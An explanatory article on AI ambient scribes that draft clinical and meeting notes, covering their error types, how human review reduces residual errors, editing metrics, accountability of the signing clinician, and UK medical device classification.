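# Human oversight of AI-drafted clinical and meeting notes: when a tool assists and when it replaces the note-taker

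## What the tools do and what "assistant" and "replacement" mean

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a clinical note from it. UK official documents call it ambient voice technology (AVT). Older dictation software typed out what a doctor dictated, whereas an AI scribe uses a language model to select and rewrite the parts of the consultation that go into the note. Similar products summarise meetings, in hospitals and elsewhere.

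Makers, regulators and hospitals usually call such a product an assistant, meaning that it produces a draft, a person checks it, and the checked text becomes the record. NHS England's *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, an overview for the boards of health service organisations, describes a draft "for review and validation after the visit". This description affects how many mistakes a hospital can tolerate and who is responsible for them, and in Britain it helps determine whether the product counts as a medical device.

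The tools are already in ordinary use. The American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found that 28% of US physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, an online network for US physicians, reported 29% for voice-based documentation and ambient scribes, according to the trade news site HIT Consultant (2026). The AMA's question also covers billing software, so the close match is partly coincidence. Uptake can be much higher within a single organisation. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) found near-universal adoption among eligible physicians at one large academic health network.

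### From the conversation to the record

Suppose a woman of 58 comes with her husband to see her general practitioner (GP) about a dry cough that has lasted two months. She takes ramipril, a blood pressure drug that can cause a cough, and is allergic to penicillin. The GP asks whether she minds the software, starts the recording and does not type. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same routine in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands.

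A microphone in a phone or computer picks up the voices, and the device converts the sound into numbers. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that every later step works on the output of the step before it, with no access to the room. Anything nobody said aloud is therefore missing from the start. If the GP listens to the patient's chest, finds it clear and says nothing, the software has no chest findings to put in the note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) calls such material "beyond-transcript". In that study, therapists wrote it from watching and handling the patient, from measurements, from the chart or from their own judgement. A human note-taker in the room might have seen the GP use the stethoscope, and *Beyond human ears* makes the same point about body language and visible distress. Some of the English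 doctors compensated by talking more. One GP described to Cresswell and colleagues announcing each action "as if there was a ghost in the room".

Speech-recognition software then turns the signal into words. The same sound can often be written in more than one way, so the software picks a likely version based on the sound and the patterns in its training data. Noise, overlapping talk and rare terms make errors more likely. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and several complained about how the tools handled the names of less common medicines, including chemotherapy infusions. Kuhn also cites work on home-health visits in which speech recognition did worse for Black patients than for White patients.

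The software must also identify who was speaking. It groups stretches of speech by voice and gives each group a role such as clinician, patient or relative. If the husband says he had asthma as a boy and the software labels him as the patient, the note records asthma in his wife's history, which is misleading when she has had a cough for two months. The mistake is hard to see because the words are correct.

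*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* followed 20 interpreter errors in simulated consultations through two products, and 11 of them reached the note in one product and 12 in the other. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, eight reached the note in the first product and all ten in the second. Only three and two of the ten errors in interpreting the clinician's words did, perhaps because the clinician's original sentence was also on the recording. Transcript errors may reach the note less often. Kuhn reports a test of five platforms by Anderson and colleagues in which about a fifth of them did. Some errors disappear without anyone correcting them because a note leaves out most of what people say and context often makes clear what a misheard word should be.

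Next, a large language model writes the draft. It splits the transcript into small units of text, represents them as numbers and builds the note piece by piece, computing at each point which continuation is likely given the transcript, the text so far and any instructions. The instructions often include a template with headings such as history, examination and plan. Unlike transcription, which only has to be faithful, drafting involves choosing what matters clinically and what the note can safely leave out. *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, treats that choice as a matter of judgement.

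Drafts can contain errors even when the transcript is perfect. The GP says that the cough is possibly due to the ramipril, and the draft gives "ramipril-induced cough" as the diagnosis. Clinicians at Irvine repeatedly described drafts that turned a possibility into a definite statement in this way. They also found drafts that kept the first version of a patient's story after the patient had corrected it. Other drafts fill in missing details. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a note that gave a calendar date when the patient had said only "yesterday", and another that supplied a first name for a patient whose name was inaudible and used it throughout. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reports that two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations by presenting the patient's history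 as examination findings.

The draft then goes to the GP, who reads, corrects and signs it. Some products are built into the electronic health record. With a stand-alone product, the clinician has to copy and paste the text into the record and may paste it into the wrong patient's file. Signing makes the clinician responsible for the content and also affects how others read the note. A hospital doctor who opens it six months later will take "chest clear" to mean that a colleague listened to the patient's chest and found it clear.

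Checking is the weak point at this stage. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the risks that hospitals need to manage. Even a conscientious GP who is running 40 minutes late and has just read six good drafts will probably skim the seventh, which will read as smoothly as the others even if it is wrong. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians changed nothing in 143 of the 960 notes for which editing data were available. The figure doesn't show how many of those 143 drafts needed no changes and how many nobody read properly.

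### Four kinds of error

The examples below all come from the invented consultation about the cough.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something established in the conversation that the note should contain and does not | The patient mentions her penicillin allergy; the note has no entry for allergies |
| Hallucination | Content that nothing in the conversation supports | The note records advice on giving up smoking; nobody mentioned smoking |
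| Misattribution | A real statement under the wrong person's name | The husband's childhood asthma appears in his wife's history |
| Accidental inclusion | Something people really said that does not belong in the note | The patient jokes that her sister swears by whisky and honey; the treatment plan lists whisky and honey |

Real cases are much like these. *One note in three* describes a consultation in which the clinician asked about allergies, got an answer and prescribed a drug, but the note didn't mention allergies. Clinicians at Irvine had seen a spouse's transplant recorded in the patient's own history. They had also seen a draft that included a chemotherapy order because a nurse had come into the room to talk about someone else.

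The type of error is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk if nobody corrected it). Leaving out a conversation about supplements got a 1, but leaving out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed got a 5. An instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was never the plan, got a 4.

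Researchers also define the categories differently. Taylor and colleagues count misattribution as a form of accidental inclusion. They define an omission as information that the physician would have put in the note when writing it unaided. The GP's silent chest examination is an omission by that definition, but not by the one in the table, because it was never part of the conversation. These differences alone could lead two studies of the same drafts to report quite different totals.

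Omissions are also hard for the person checking to catch. A clinician who recognises a false statement in the note can delete it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* observes that to notice a missing statement, the clinician has to reconstruct the visit from memory, which is part of the work the software was meant to remove.

### Four arrangements for checking

A product's intended purpose, as device regulators use the term, is the use its maker states in the labelling, instructions and promotional material. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, gives the definition in UK law. A hospital may use the product differently. In assistant use, a person checks every output before anyone relies on it. In replacement use, the output enters the record, is sent to someone or leads to some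 action without that check. Most uses between a fully checked note and a fully automatic one follow one of four arrangements.

**A clinician edits the draft.** Cresswell and colleagues observed this routine, and most official guidance assumes it. The clinician was in the room and can check the draft against a fresh memory, but is usually the busiest person available.

**A human scribe edits the draft and the clinician signs.** Human scribes write or correct notes for a clinician, and did so long before the software existed. *Medical Scribes and Patient Safety* (Woodcock and Bergstrom, 2019) describes scribing in the United States as unregulated, with no compulsory certification or standard job description. The Joint Commission's *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes*, guidance from a US healthcare accreditor, calls for training in medical terminology, privacy law, billing and the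 record system. Under this guidance, scribes may enter orders at a clinician's direction, but a scribe without the authority to submit an order should leave it pending until a licensed or certified colleague has verified it. The hazards the Joint Commission identified include clinicians failing to verify what their scribes have entered, a problem that predates language models.

Some companies now have human scribes edit the software's drafts. ScribeEMR's *AI Medical Scribing* describes a service in which the AI scribe drafts the note, a trained specialist refines it, and the physician does the final review and signs it. A specialist who was not at the consultation can correct the wording and spot contradictions, but would struggle to find omissions without the recording or transcript.

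A hospital might set the software to file every draft at midnight unless the clinician has changed or rejected it. Clinicians will read some drafts carefully and others not at all, and the record won't show which. Because silence counts as approval, this is replacement use, even though a person could have stepped in.

**The tool files the note and acts on it.** The MHRA gives the example of an agent that saves transcripts to the patient's record without review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. It classes that product as a medical device. In the cough example, the tool might order a chest X-ray by itself, so an error in the transcript could lead to a test before anyone had read the note.

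The same software can serve in all four. The clinicians at Irvine used a product called Abridge and edited its drafts themselves, while ScribeEMR names Abridge among the tools its human reviewers work with. The language model need not differ between those two settings. Automatic filing would require changes to permissions and to the software around the model, and some of the parts already exist. NHS England lists filling in health records and suggesting referrals among the things ambient scribes can do, although in the same guidance it tells organisations to make sure that users approve outputs before anything further happens. "Assistant" therefore describes an arrangement of people and permissions around a model. A maker that calls its product an assistant is partly predicting how hospital staff will behave, and that prediction can fail with no change to the product. A clinician who signs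 every draft unread has moved from assistant use to replacement use, regardless of the terms of the contract.

### How a meeting summary differs

Software that summarises a meeting goes through the same steps, from recording to transcript to draft. But a consultation usually has one patient and two or three speakers, while a meeting may have a dozen speakers. Much of the value of a meeting summary is in recording who agreed to do what, so a wrong speaker label does more damage. Suppose that at a hospital meeting about late discharges, a manager asks whether the pharmacy could deliver medicines by noon, and the pharmacist says she will look into it. The summary then records "Pharmacy to deliver by noon from Monday", a commitment the pharmacist did not make.

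Often no one is responsible for catching that. A clinician signs a clinical note, but many meeting summaries go out to the invitation list and stand unless somebody complains. This is the third arrangement above, though no one chose it. The pharmacist may never open the message. The people most likely to rely on the summary are those who missed the meeting, and they can't check it against their own memory of the conversation.

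## How intended use changes which errors can be tolerated

A mistake in a draft does harm only if it is still there when someone relies on the text. The acceptable error rate for a tool therefore depends on who checks its drafts and how many mistakes they catch.

### Residual error

Let *p* be the share of drafts that contain a serious error, and let *m* be the miss rate, here the share of those drafts that reviewers approve with the error still in place. The share of finished notes with a serious error is then

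residual rate = *p* × *m*

A hospital that wants to keep this rate below a limit *r* can accept a draft error rate of up to *r*/*m*. Suppose it sets *r* at 0.5%, or one finished note in 200.

| Review | Miss rate *m* | Highest acceptable draft error rate *r*/*m* |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the drafts | 100% | 0.5% |
| Reviewers miss two serious errors in three | 67% | 0.75% |
| Reviewers miss one serious error in ten | 10% | 5% |

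If reviewers miss one in ten serious errors, a tool can make ten times as many as an unchecked tool without leaving more of them in the final notes, but if reviewers miss two in three, it can make only 1.5 times as many. Use as an assistant therefore justifies a higher error rate only to the extent that reviewers catch the errors. A maker who relies on review is assuming a value for *m*, the share of serious errors that reviewers miss, even if the maker doesn't state it.

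The pilot at the University of California, Davis, produced 7,545 drafts, and physicians found a serious error in 5.3% of the sample they rated. If that rate held for all the drafts, about 400 had a serious error. Reviewers who missed two thirds of them would sign about 270 flawed notes, and reviewers who missed a tenth would sign about 40. The 270 is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened at Davis, because the two-thirds miss rate comes from an experiment with replies to patients' messages rather than clinical notes. A limit of 0.5% would allow only 38 flawed notes, so reviewers would have to catch more than 90% of the serious errors.

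Researchers can measure miss rates directly. In an older form of automated documentation, a physician dictated a note, speech-recognition software typed it, a professional transcriptionist edited the text and the physician signed it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) took 217 such notes from two US health systems and compared the text at each stage with the original dictation. They found clinically significant errors in 138 notes after speech recognition, 32 after the transcriptionist's edit and 17 after the physician's signature. The miss rate was therefore roughly 23% for the transcriptionists and 53% for the physicians, for a combined miss rate of about 12%.

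*For the record* cites the overall fall as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, but most of the fall came from the transcriptionists, and the usual AI scribe routine has no such stage. The physicians had dictated the notes themselves and still signed about half of the flawed ones that reached them, although the transcriptionists had probably already removed the easier errors. The formula also does not account for mistakes introduced during review. Zhou and colleagues' list of error types includes spelling mistakes that transcriptionists made while editing.

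The share of drafts with serious errors (*p*) and the share of those errors that reviewers miss (*m*) may not be independent. Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) warned in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* that time pressure or unwarranted trust could stop doctors from reviewing machine-drafted notes properly. Suppose a new version of a tool cuts serious errors from 5% of drafts to 1%. Its users find fewer mistakes, read less closely and start to miss half of the serious errors instead of a tenth. Serious errors would then remain in 0.5% of reviewed notes, the same as before.

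### Weighting errors by what happens next

The formula treats all serious errors alike. A fuller version adds up the expected harm over each type of error *i*:

expected harm per note = Σ *p*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

Here *a* is the chance that someone acts on the error before anyone corrects it, and *h* is the harm that follows if they do. Few hospitals could estimate either reliably, but the expression helps in working out which circumstances matter and why.

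Types of error differ in how often they occur, how serious they are, and how easily reviewers catch them. At Davis, Taylor and colleagues found omissions in 64 of the rated notes and hallucinations in 41. But the physicians rated nine of the hallucinations as serious and only seven of the omissions, though these numbers are small. Omissions are also hard to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a review study in which clinicians found only about half of them, even with the source document beside them.

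A reviewer who was in the room can check the draft from memory and, as Moramarco and colleagues pointed out in 2021, doesn't have to read a source document first. But if an interpreter leaves out part of what a patient says, a clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language won't notice if the draft omits it too. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one of the two products carried six of the nine interpreter omissions into the note, and the other carried seven.

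The advantage also fades with time. In Zhou and colleagues' study, physicians took a median of 23 hours and a mean of more than four days to sign a note after the transcriptionist returned it, and one note went unsigned for 146 days. By then a physician may remember little of the visit beyond what the note contains. How soon the next person reads the note also affects *a*. If the patient goes straight from the clinic to the emergency department, the doctor there may act on the note within the hour. If nobody opens the note until next year's check-up, there is more time to correct it, although someone still has to notice the error.

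Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, writes that handovers, billing codes, decisions about continuing care and the medico-legal record all depend on clinical notes. The people who use a note for these purposes differ in which errors they can spot. A GP who has known a patient for ten years will probably notice that the note has left out her diabetes, but a locum who has never met her will not. A billing clerk may have no reason to doubt a recorded examination that never took place. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, observe that later readers have difficulty detecting wrong details when the overall story is plausible, and that these details can then spread as people copy text from one note to the next.

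A clinician can correct a wrong dose in a note in seconds, but the correction comes too late if the patient has already taken it. Corrections may also fail to reach copies of the note, and some products now reuse old notes automatically. In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026) describe a scribe made by their company, Knowtex, that drafts each new note using the ones a clinician signed at earlier visits. An error the clinician misses when signing one note could reappear in the next draft, and the clinician may be less inclined to question it because it matches the record.

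### Three errors under four arrangements

To see how these circumstances combine, suppose the draft note for the patient with the cough has a clumsy phrase ("a cough which is dry and is a cough of two months"), omits her penicillin allergy and reports a chest examination that the GP never carried out.

| Arrangement | Clumsy phrase | Missing allergy | Invented examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician edits the draft | Harmless; the GP may not bother to fix it | Acceptable only if the GP remembers the allergy or checks the existing record | The GP knows it is false, but has to read the line |
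| Human scribe edits, clinician signs | The scribe fixes it | The scribe can find it with the recording, but probably not without | The scribe can't tell an invented examination from a silent one, so the GP still has to catch it |
| Draft files itself unless the clinician objects | Harmless | It reaches the record whenever the GP doesn't look | It enters the record as the GP's own finding |
| Tool files the note and acts on it | Harmless unless the software misreads it | The software could propose a penicillin before anyone has read the note | The software could take a clear chest as a reason not to order an X-ray |

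Clumsy phrasing is tolerable in almost every use, and a hospital that counted it as an error when judging whether a tool can file notes automatically would be measuring the wrong thing.

The allergy error is more serious, and recorded examples show how easily a reader could miss it. In one of the dictations that Zhou and colleagues studied, a physician listed allergies to furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine and yellow dye. The software typed only "Allergies: Yellow dye". A reader might have questioned a blank space, but this line looks complete. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a 2026 test on simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known", which is worse because it implies to the next prescriber that somebody asked. The harm depends partly on what else is in the record. If the penicillin allergy is already on a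 separate allergy list, the prescribing software may still give a warning. If the patient first mentioned it at this visit, the note may be the only place it could have appeared.

Intended use matters most for the invented examination. Only the GP, the patient and her husband know for certain whether it took place, and the patient and her husband may never see the note. Neither a human scribe with the recording nor a second program with the transcript can tell, because the GP may have examined her in silence. A tool that sometimes invents examinations may therefore be acceptable when the clinician reads every draft carefully, but not when drafts are filed automatically, even at the same error rate.

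A developer can also reduce the risk from errors by limiting what the tool writes. Knoll, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software*, describe a three-week live test with five GPs at Babylon, a British digital healthcare company. The developers worried that mistakes in the drafts might mislead the doctors or influence their clinical decisions, so they removed diagnosis and treatment advice from the training data and retrained the software to write only the history and examination. They also told the GPs to keep recording the key information by hand and reminded them that they remained legally responsible for the notes. The tool was therefore strictly an assistant, and the GPs had a second record that did not depend on it, but they still had to do much of the typing.

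### The cost of checking and the errors of human notes

As the tool improves, clinicians spend more review time for each serious error they catch. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, editing the 7,545 Davis drafts would take about 566 hours. If reviewers caught nine tenths of the 400 or so serious errors, they would spend about an hour and a half per error caught. If they caught a third, they would spend more than four hours. If a better tool made serious errors in only 0.5% of drafts, reviewers who caught nine tenths of them would spend nearly 17 hours per error caught.

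These figures overstate the burden, because the same editing also removes minor errors and makes the note easier to read. But they help explain why hospitals may want to cut back on review as drafts get better. Ekstrom cites a study of five US academic health systems in which AI scribes reduced documentation time only modestly. A thorough check of every draft could use up much of such a saving.

AI-drafted notes should be compared with the notes clinicians write themselves, which also contain errors, rather than with a perfect note. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) asked five GPs to listen to 57 mock consultations and correct five notes for each. Software had written four of the notes and the consulting doctor had written the fifth, but the GPs did not know this. On average,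 they found 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in the doctors' notes, compared with 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions in the software's. Some of the supposed errors were differences of opinion. When a senior clinician re-examined two of the doctors' notes, he agreed with the criticisms of one but found nothing wrong with the other, where the GPs had marked reasonable medical inferences as mistakes.

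*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a 2024 study of 49 recorded visits at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, found that the notes omitted most of the issues patients raised. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that reviewers could not verify, although some of it may have come from earlier records.

Notes written by people also record examinations that may never have taken place. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) sent observers to follow nine emergency physicians in training through 180 consultations. The physicians believed the study was about how they used their time. Among entries that an onlooker could check, the observers confirmed only 53.2% of the body systems recorded as examined. The share was almost the same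 with and without a human scribe. Berdahl and colleagues suspected that text filled in automatically by the record system was part of the cause.

A tool that invents examinations only as often as physicians do could still be more dangerous, because it may invent ones that matter more. It may therefore be unsafe for a hospital to set *r* at the human error rate and let any tool that matches it file notes unchecked. The emergency physicians' unconfirmed examinations were mostly ones that mattered little to the case. For patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, the observers failed to confirm the examination of that region in only 3 of 55 notes that recorded one, but they failed to confirm an ear, nose and throat examination in 27 of 33. A language model that invents an examination because it is plausible might do the reverse. For a patient with a cough, the most plausible examination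 to add is of the chest, which is also the one that matters most.

### Editing effort as a measure of quality

Hospitals rarely know *p* or *m*, because they would have to compare notes with recordings to find out. They can easily measure how much clinicians change the drafts. Machine translation researchers had long judged software by how much correction its output needed, and the group at Babylon, working with the University of Aberdeen, applied the idea to consultation notes.

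The 2021 study included only three doctors and three mock consultations. Editing a draft was usually quicker than writing a note from scratch, but one doctor spent four and a half minutes editing a draft after writing the same note unaided in about four. Another doctor became so frustrated with one draft that they replaced it with their own text. One participant worried that editing took more mental effort than writing, even when it took less time.

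In the larger 2022 study, the software the GPs worked in timed their corrections. They spent an average of 136.4 seconds correcting a generated note and 96.5 seconds correcting one written by a doctor. Editing time rose with the number of errors, and it correlated more strongly with omissions (0.77) than with incorrect statements (0.54). Moramarco and colleagues suggested that typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting or changing a false one. The GPs often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.67 is the lowest level that could be considered acceptable, they reached 0.54 on which notes took longest to edit and 0.37 on the number of omissions, partly because some doctors write much fuller notes than others.

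In Knoll and colleagues' live test, all five GPs went back to writing notes by hand in difficult consultations, such as those about mental health or several connected problems. Drafts that clinicians abandon may never enter the editing statistics, so a tool can look better because people avoid it for the hardest cases.

Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, accepted that editing time was a better guide to a draft's usefulness than general ratings, but objected that it was expensive to collect, subjective and did not show what had gone wrong. They proposed that a clinician listen to the recording, list every fact and mark each as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Other clinicians then check the draft against the list. These clinicians agreed with each other much more than those in the earlier study did, although the data were different. A checklist for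 a ten-minute consultation had 56 items on average and took about an hour to write, which makes the method hard to use outside research.

The language models in these studies are long out of date, but the problem with measuring editing effort remains. Editing effort shows how much work a draft leaves for the clinician, which is useful if the aim is to save time. It is a poor guide to safety, because reviewers spend no time editing errors they miss, and a dangerous error can be quick to fix. Zhou and colleagues found a dictation in which the software had turned "there is distal biliary obstruction" into "there is no distal biliary obstruction", which can be corrected by deleting one word.

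Much editing has little to do with errors. Guo and colleagues analysed 713 edits at Irvine and found that 40.0% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication, while far fewer concerned wording or style. They did not check whether the drafts had been wrong or the final notes were right, so these figures do not show how many edits corrected mistakes. In interviews, clinicians also said that they edited to satisfy billing rules, protect themselves legally and shorten notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mostly deleted, condensed and reorganised, and that some changed very little while others rewrote heavily.

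At Davis, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, about four times as much as the family doctors, yet they gave full marks for quality to all 26 drafts they rated. There were only three of these specialists, and the notes they edited were not necessarily the ones they rated, but these figures give little support to the idea that heavy editing meant bad drafts.

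Makers now use the same kind of measure on a much larger scale. Kang and Zhang calculate the share of a draft's text that survives into the signed note, and report 97.99% for Knowtex's product over more than a million consultations. They state that accepted text is not necessarily correct. Their score also leaves out text that the clinician adds, so adding a missing allergy would not lower it. A separate measure of completeness is meant to cover such additions, but Kang and Zhang withhold the result. They acknowledge that without it, readers can't tell whether clinicians kept useful clinical content or standard template text that they never intended to change. They also propose tracking review time, since high retention with almost no reading time suggests that clinicians are approving drafts unread, but they publish no review times for these consultations.

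## The case that the person who signs should answer for the note

Measures of editing don't settle who should answer for the mistakes that clinicians accept. By long custom, the clinician who signed the note does, and there are good arguments for that custom.

If the maker, the hospital or the regulator had to answer for the line about the chest examination that never happened, they would first have to ask the GP. Only the GP knows how firmly the remark about ramipril was meant. The GP can also correct the draft in seconds, or discard it and write the note by hand, as the doctors in the Babylon trial did after difficult consultations.

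Doctors already answer for words they did not type, whether they dictated them or a human scribe wrote them. US hospitals accept notes from scribes who are not required to be certified, because a clinician will read and sign the notes. On this view, it would be odd to require certification for software that does the same job under the same supervision. The comparison is weakest on scale, because one scribe's bad habit affects the notes of a few doctors, whereas a fault in a widely used product can recur in thousands of consultations, and each clinician may see too few of them to notice the pattern.

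If the clinician, the hospital and the maker of the tool share responsibility for an error, each has some reason to hope that another has caught it. A GP who alone answers for a missing penicillin allergy has a strong reason to check for it before signing, even when the clinic is running late. Having one person responsible also means that a doctor who reads the note six months later knows whom to call.

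In the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the two doctors who chaired the expert inquiry write that patients and carers consistently stressed human oversight, and that people wanted reassurance that accountability would remain clear. That supports making someone answerable for the note, though it doesn't establish that it should be the person who signs.

Supporters also worry about delay. A maker whose product counts as a medical device has to comply with device law before selling it, and for riskier devices an outside body has to certify the product first, which can take a long time. If a clinician's review can replace that process, useful tools reach clinics sooner. In its September 2025 announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the British government blamed regulatory uncertainty for holding back AI note-taking assistants,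 and cited early tests in which they had cut paperwork and allowed emergency departments to see more people.

For this argument to hold, reviewers need a fair chance of catching a mistake, though they don't have to be perfect. The physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study signed about half of the flawed notes that reached them. Someone who holds the signer responsible could reply that many of these physicians signed days after the visit, and that the remedy is to have them read the notes sooner and give them time to do it.

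### How intended purpose decides what counts as a device

Britain now relies heavily on clinicians to review the notes that ordinary AI scribes draft. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on which of these products fall under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The guidance covers England, Wales and Scotland, because Northern Ireland follows EU device law. It gives the regulator's reading of existing law and creates no new legal duties.

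The regulator starts from the product's intended purpose, and it looks for evidence of that purpose in websites, adverts and sales presentations as well as in the instructions. If the purpose is medical, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, the product is a device. Whether the product contains a language model or is used by doctors in a hospital doesn't determine whether it is a device.

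The MHRA uses the example of a medical textbook to explain why a summary can fall outside the definition. A program that displays the textbook on a screen may help a doctor diagnose a disease, but it only reproduces the text, and the doctor makes the diagnosis. The regulator applies the same reasoning to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The summary may be valuable to their decisions, but documenting a meeting is not in itself a medical purpose.

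Example 2 in the guidance is an ordinary AI scribe that summarises a consultation. The clinician reviews and corrects the summary before saving it to the record. The maker does not intend the scribe to make suggestions or add information that did not come up in the conversation. The MHRA treats this as administrative help, so the product is not a medical device.

The regulator reaches the same conclusion about software that produces a plain transcript, sorts facts from the consultation into medication and problem lists, or drafts a discharge letter using the existing record. The regulator also allows software to suggest clinical codes, the standard labels that record systems use for conditions, provided it matches them to terms the speakers used. In the cough consultation, a scribe could suggest the code for a cough because the patient and the GP talked about one. If the GP had never connected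 the cough with ramipril and the software inferred the link, its suggestion would go beyond what the regulator describes.

Three more examples show what turns a scribe into a device.

| Example in the MHRA guidance | What the software does | How the maker presents it | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Summarises the consultation for the clinician to review | As help with paperwork | No |
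| 7 | Exactly the same as Example 2 | As a product that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes" | Yes |
| 6 | Summarises the consultation and, on request, suggests diagnoses, follow-up or treatment for the clinician to review | As help with paperwork, with disclaimers, while sales material promotes "insight generation" | Yes |
| 8 | Saves the transcript without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them | As an agent that acts without a clinician's confirmation | Yes |

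The products in Examples 2 and 7 differ only in their marketing and would make the same errors. There is a reason for the law to treat them differently. A GP who has heard that the summaries guide diagnosis may rely on them more than one who has heard that they save typing, and a maker that sells a medical benefit ought to have evidence of it. But a hospital cannot judge a product's accuracy from its legal status, because a scribe with a high error rate can stay outside device law as long as its maker makes only modest claims about it.

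Makers can't escape the rule by adding a disclaimer. In Example 6, the maker states that the product offers no clinical suggestions, and an on-screen warning tells users that its insights do not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. But the maker has also built and promoted a feature that suggests diagnoses. The MHRA will not accept a general statement such as "this product is not for diagnosis" as proof if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, so marketing can bring an administrative tool under device law. The MHRA also expects makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect of the product given its design and presentation. It considers warnings the weakest way to reduce a risk and says makers should first try to design the risk out.

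The clinician also reviews the output in Example 6, so review alone does not exempt a product from device law. This fits the argument from the clinician's knowledge. The GP can compare a summary with what the patient said ten minutes ago. Remembering the conversation helps much less in judging a suggested diagnosis, because the GP also needs to know what the suggestion is based on. In Example 9, the software suggests diagnoses for a report and may show little or none of its reasoning. The MHRA concludes that the maker intends the clinician to rely on the software's answer, and classes the product as a device.

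A hallucination can put a diagnosis in the note that the GP did not make, as when the draft turns "possibly due to the ramipril" into "ramipril-induced cough". Software designed to produce diagnoses would be a medical device. But the MHRA does not regard unintended outputs as creating a new intended purpose by themselves, so a scribe that does this by accident can remain an administrative tool. The MHRA does expect makers to reduce known hazards, including hallucination, but when a product falls outside device law, the GP is still the last check for such errors.

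The MHRA's examples also don't cover a scribe that only writes summaries and files them unread. In all five examples that the MHRA places outside device law, a clinician reviews the output. Example 8 has no review, but that product also chooses and orders tests, and the MHRA gives those decisions the most weight in its explanation. A scribe that only files summaries has no obvious diagnostic purpose, so its maker might argue that it is not a device, even though nobody would be checking the notes.

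### How this departed from the 2025 position

A year earlier, NHS England had taken a stricter line in its first guidance on AI scribes, published on 27 April 2025. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* reported that under the guidance, products that only transcribed speech were "likely not medical devices", but those that used generative AI to summarise it probably were. In a law firm's commentary, *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, Sinclair McAusland understood the rule to cover summaries used for a medical purpose.

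On 9 June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, sent the health service a much firmer letter. He wrote that any product that summarised consultations needed at least Class I device status, and MedCity News described the letter as ordering organisations to stop using products that lacked it. According to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*, he complained that suppliers were approaching NHS organisations without meeting basic standards, and that non-compliant products were widely used, some on free trials. He also warned that the local trust, the GP practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using such products, as Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) recorded. A GP could therefore be liable for using an unregistered tool as well as for signing a bad note.

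NHS England kept to this position in October, when it announced plans for a national list of suppliers. Its notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), required suppliers to hold Class I status. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a web-based review from the first half of November 2025, found 118 AI scribes on offer to UK clinicians, of which only nine explicitly claimed to be Class I devices. Others may have registered without mentioning it, but a hospital comparing products would have had trouble telling which had.

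In April 2025 NHS England treated generative summarising as a sign that a product was probably a medical device. Under MHRA guidance, a summary has counted as administrative since July 2026 unless the maker gives it a medical purpose. The law itself did not change. NHS England then revised its own guidance to match the MHRA's.

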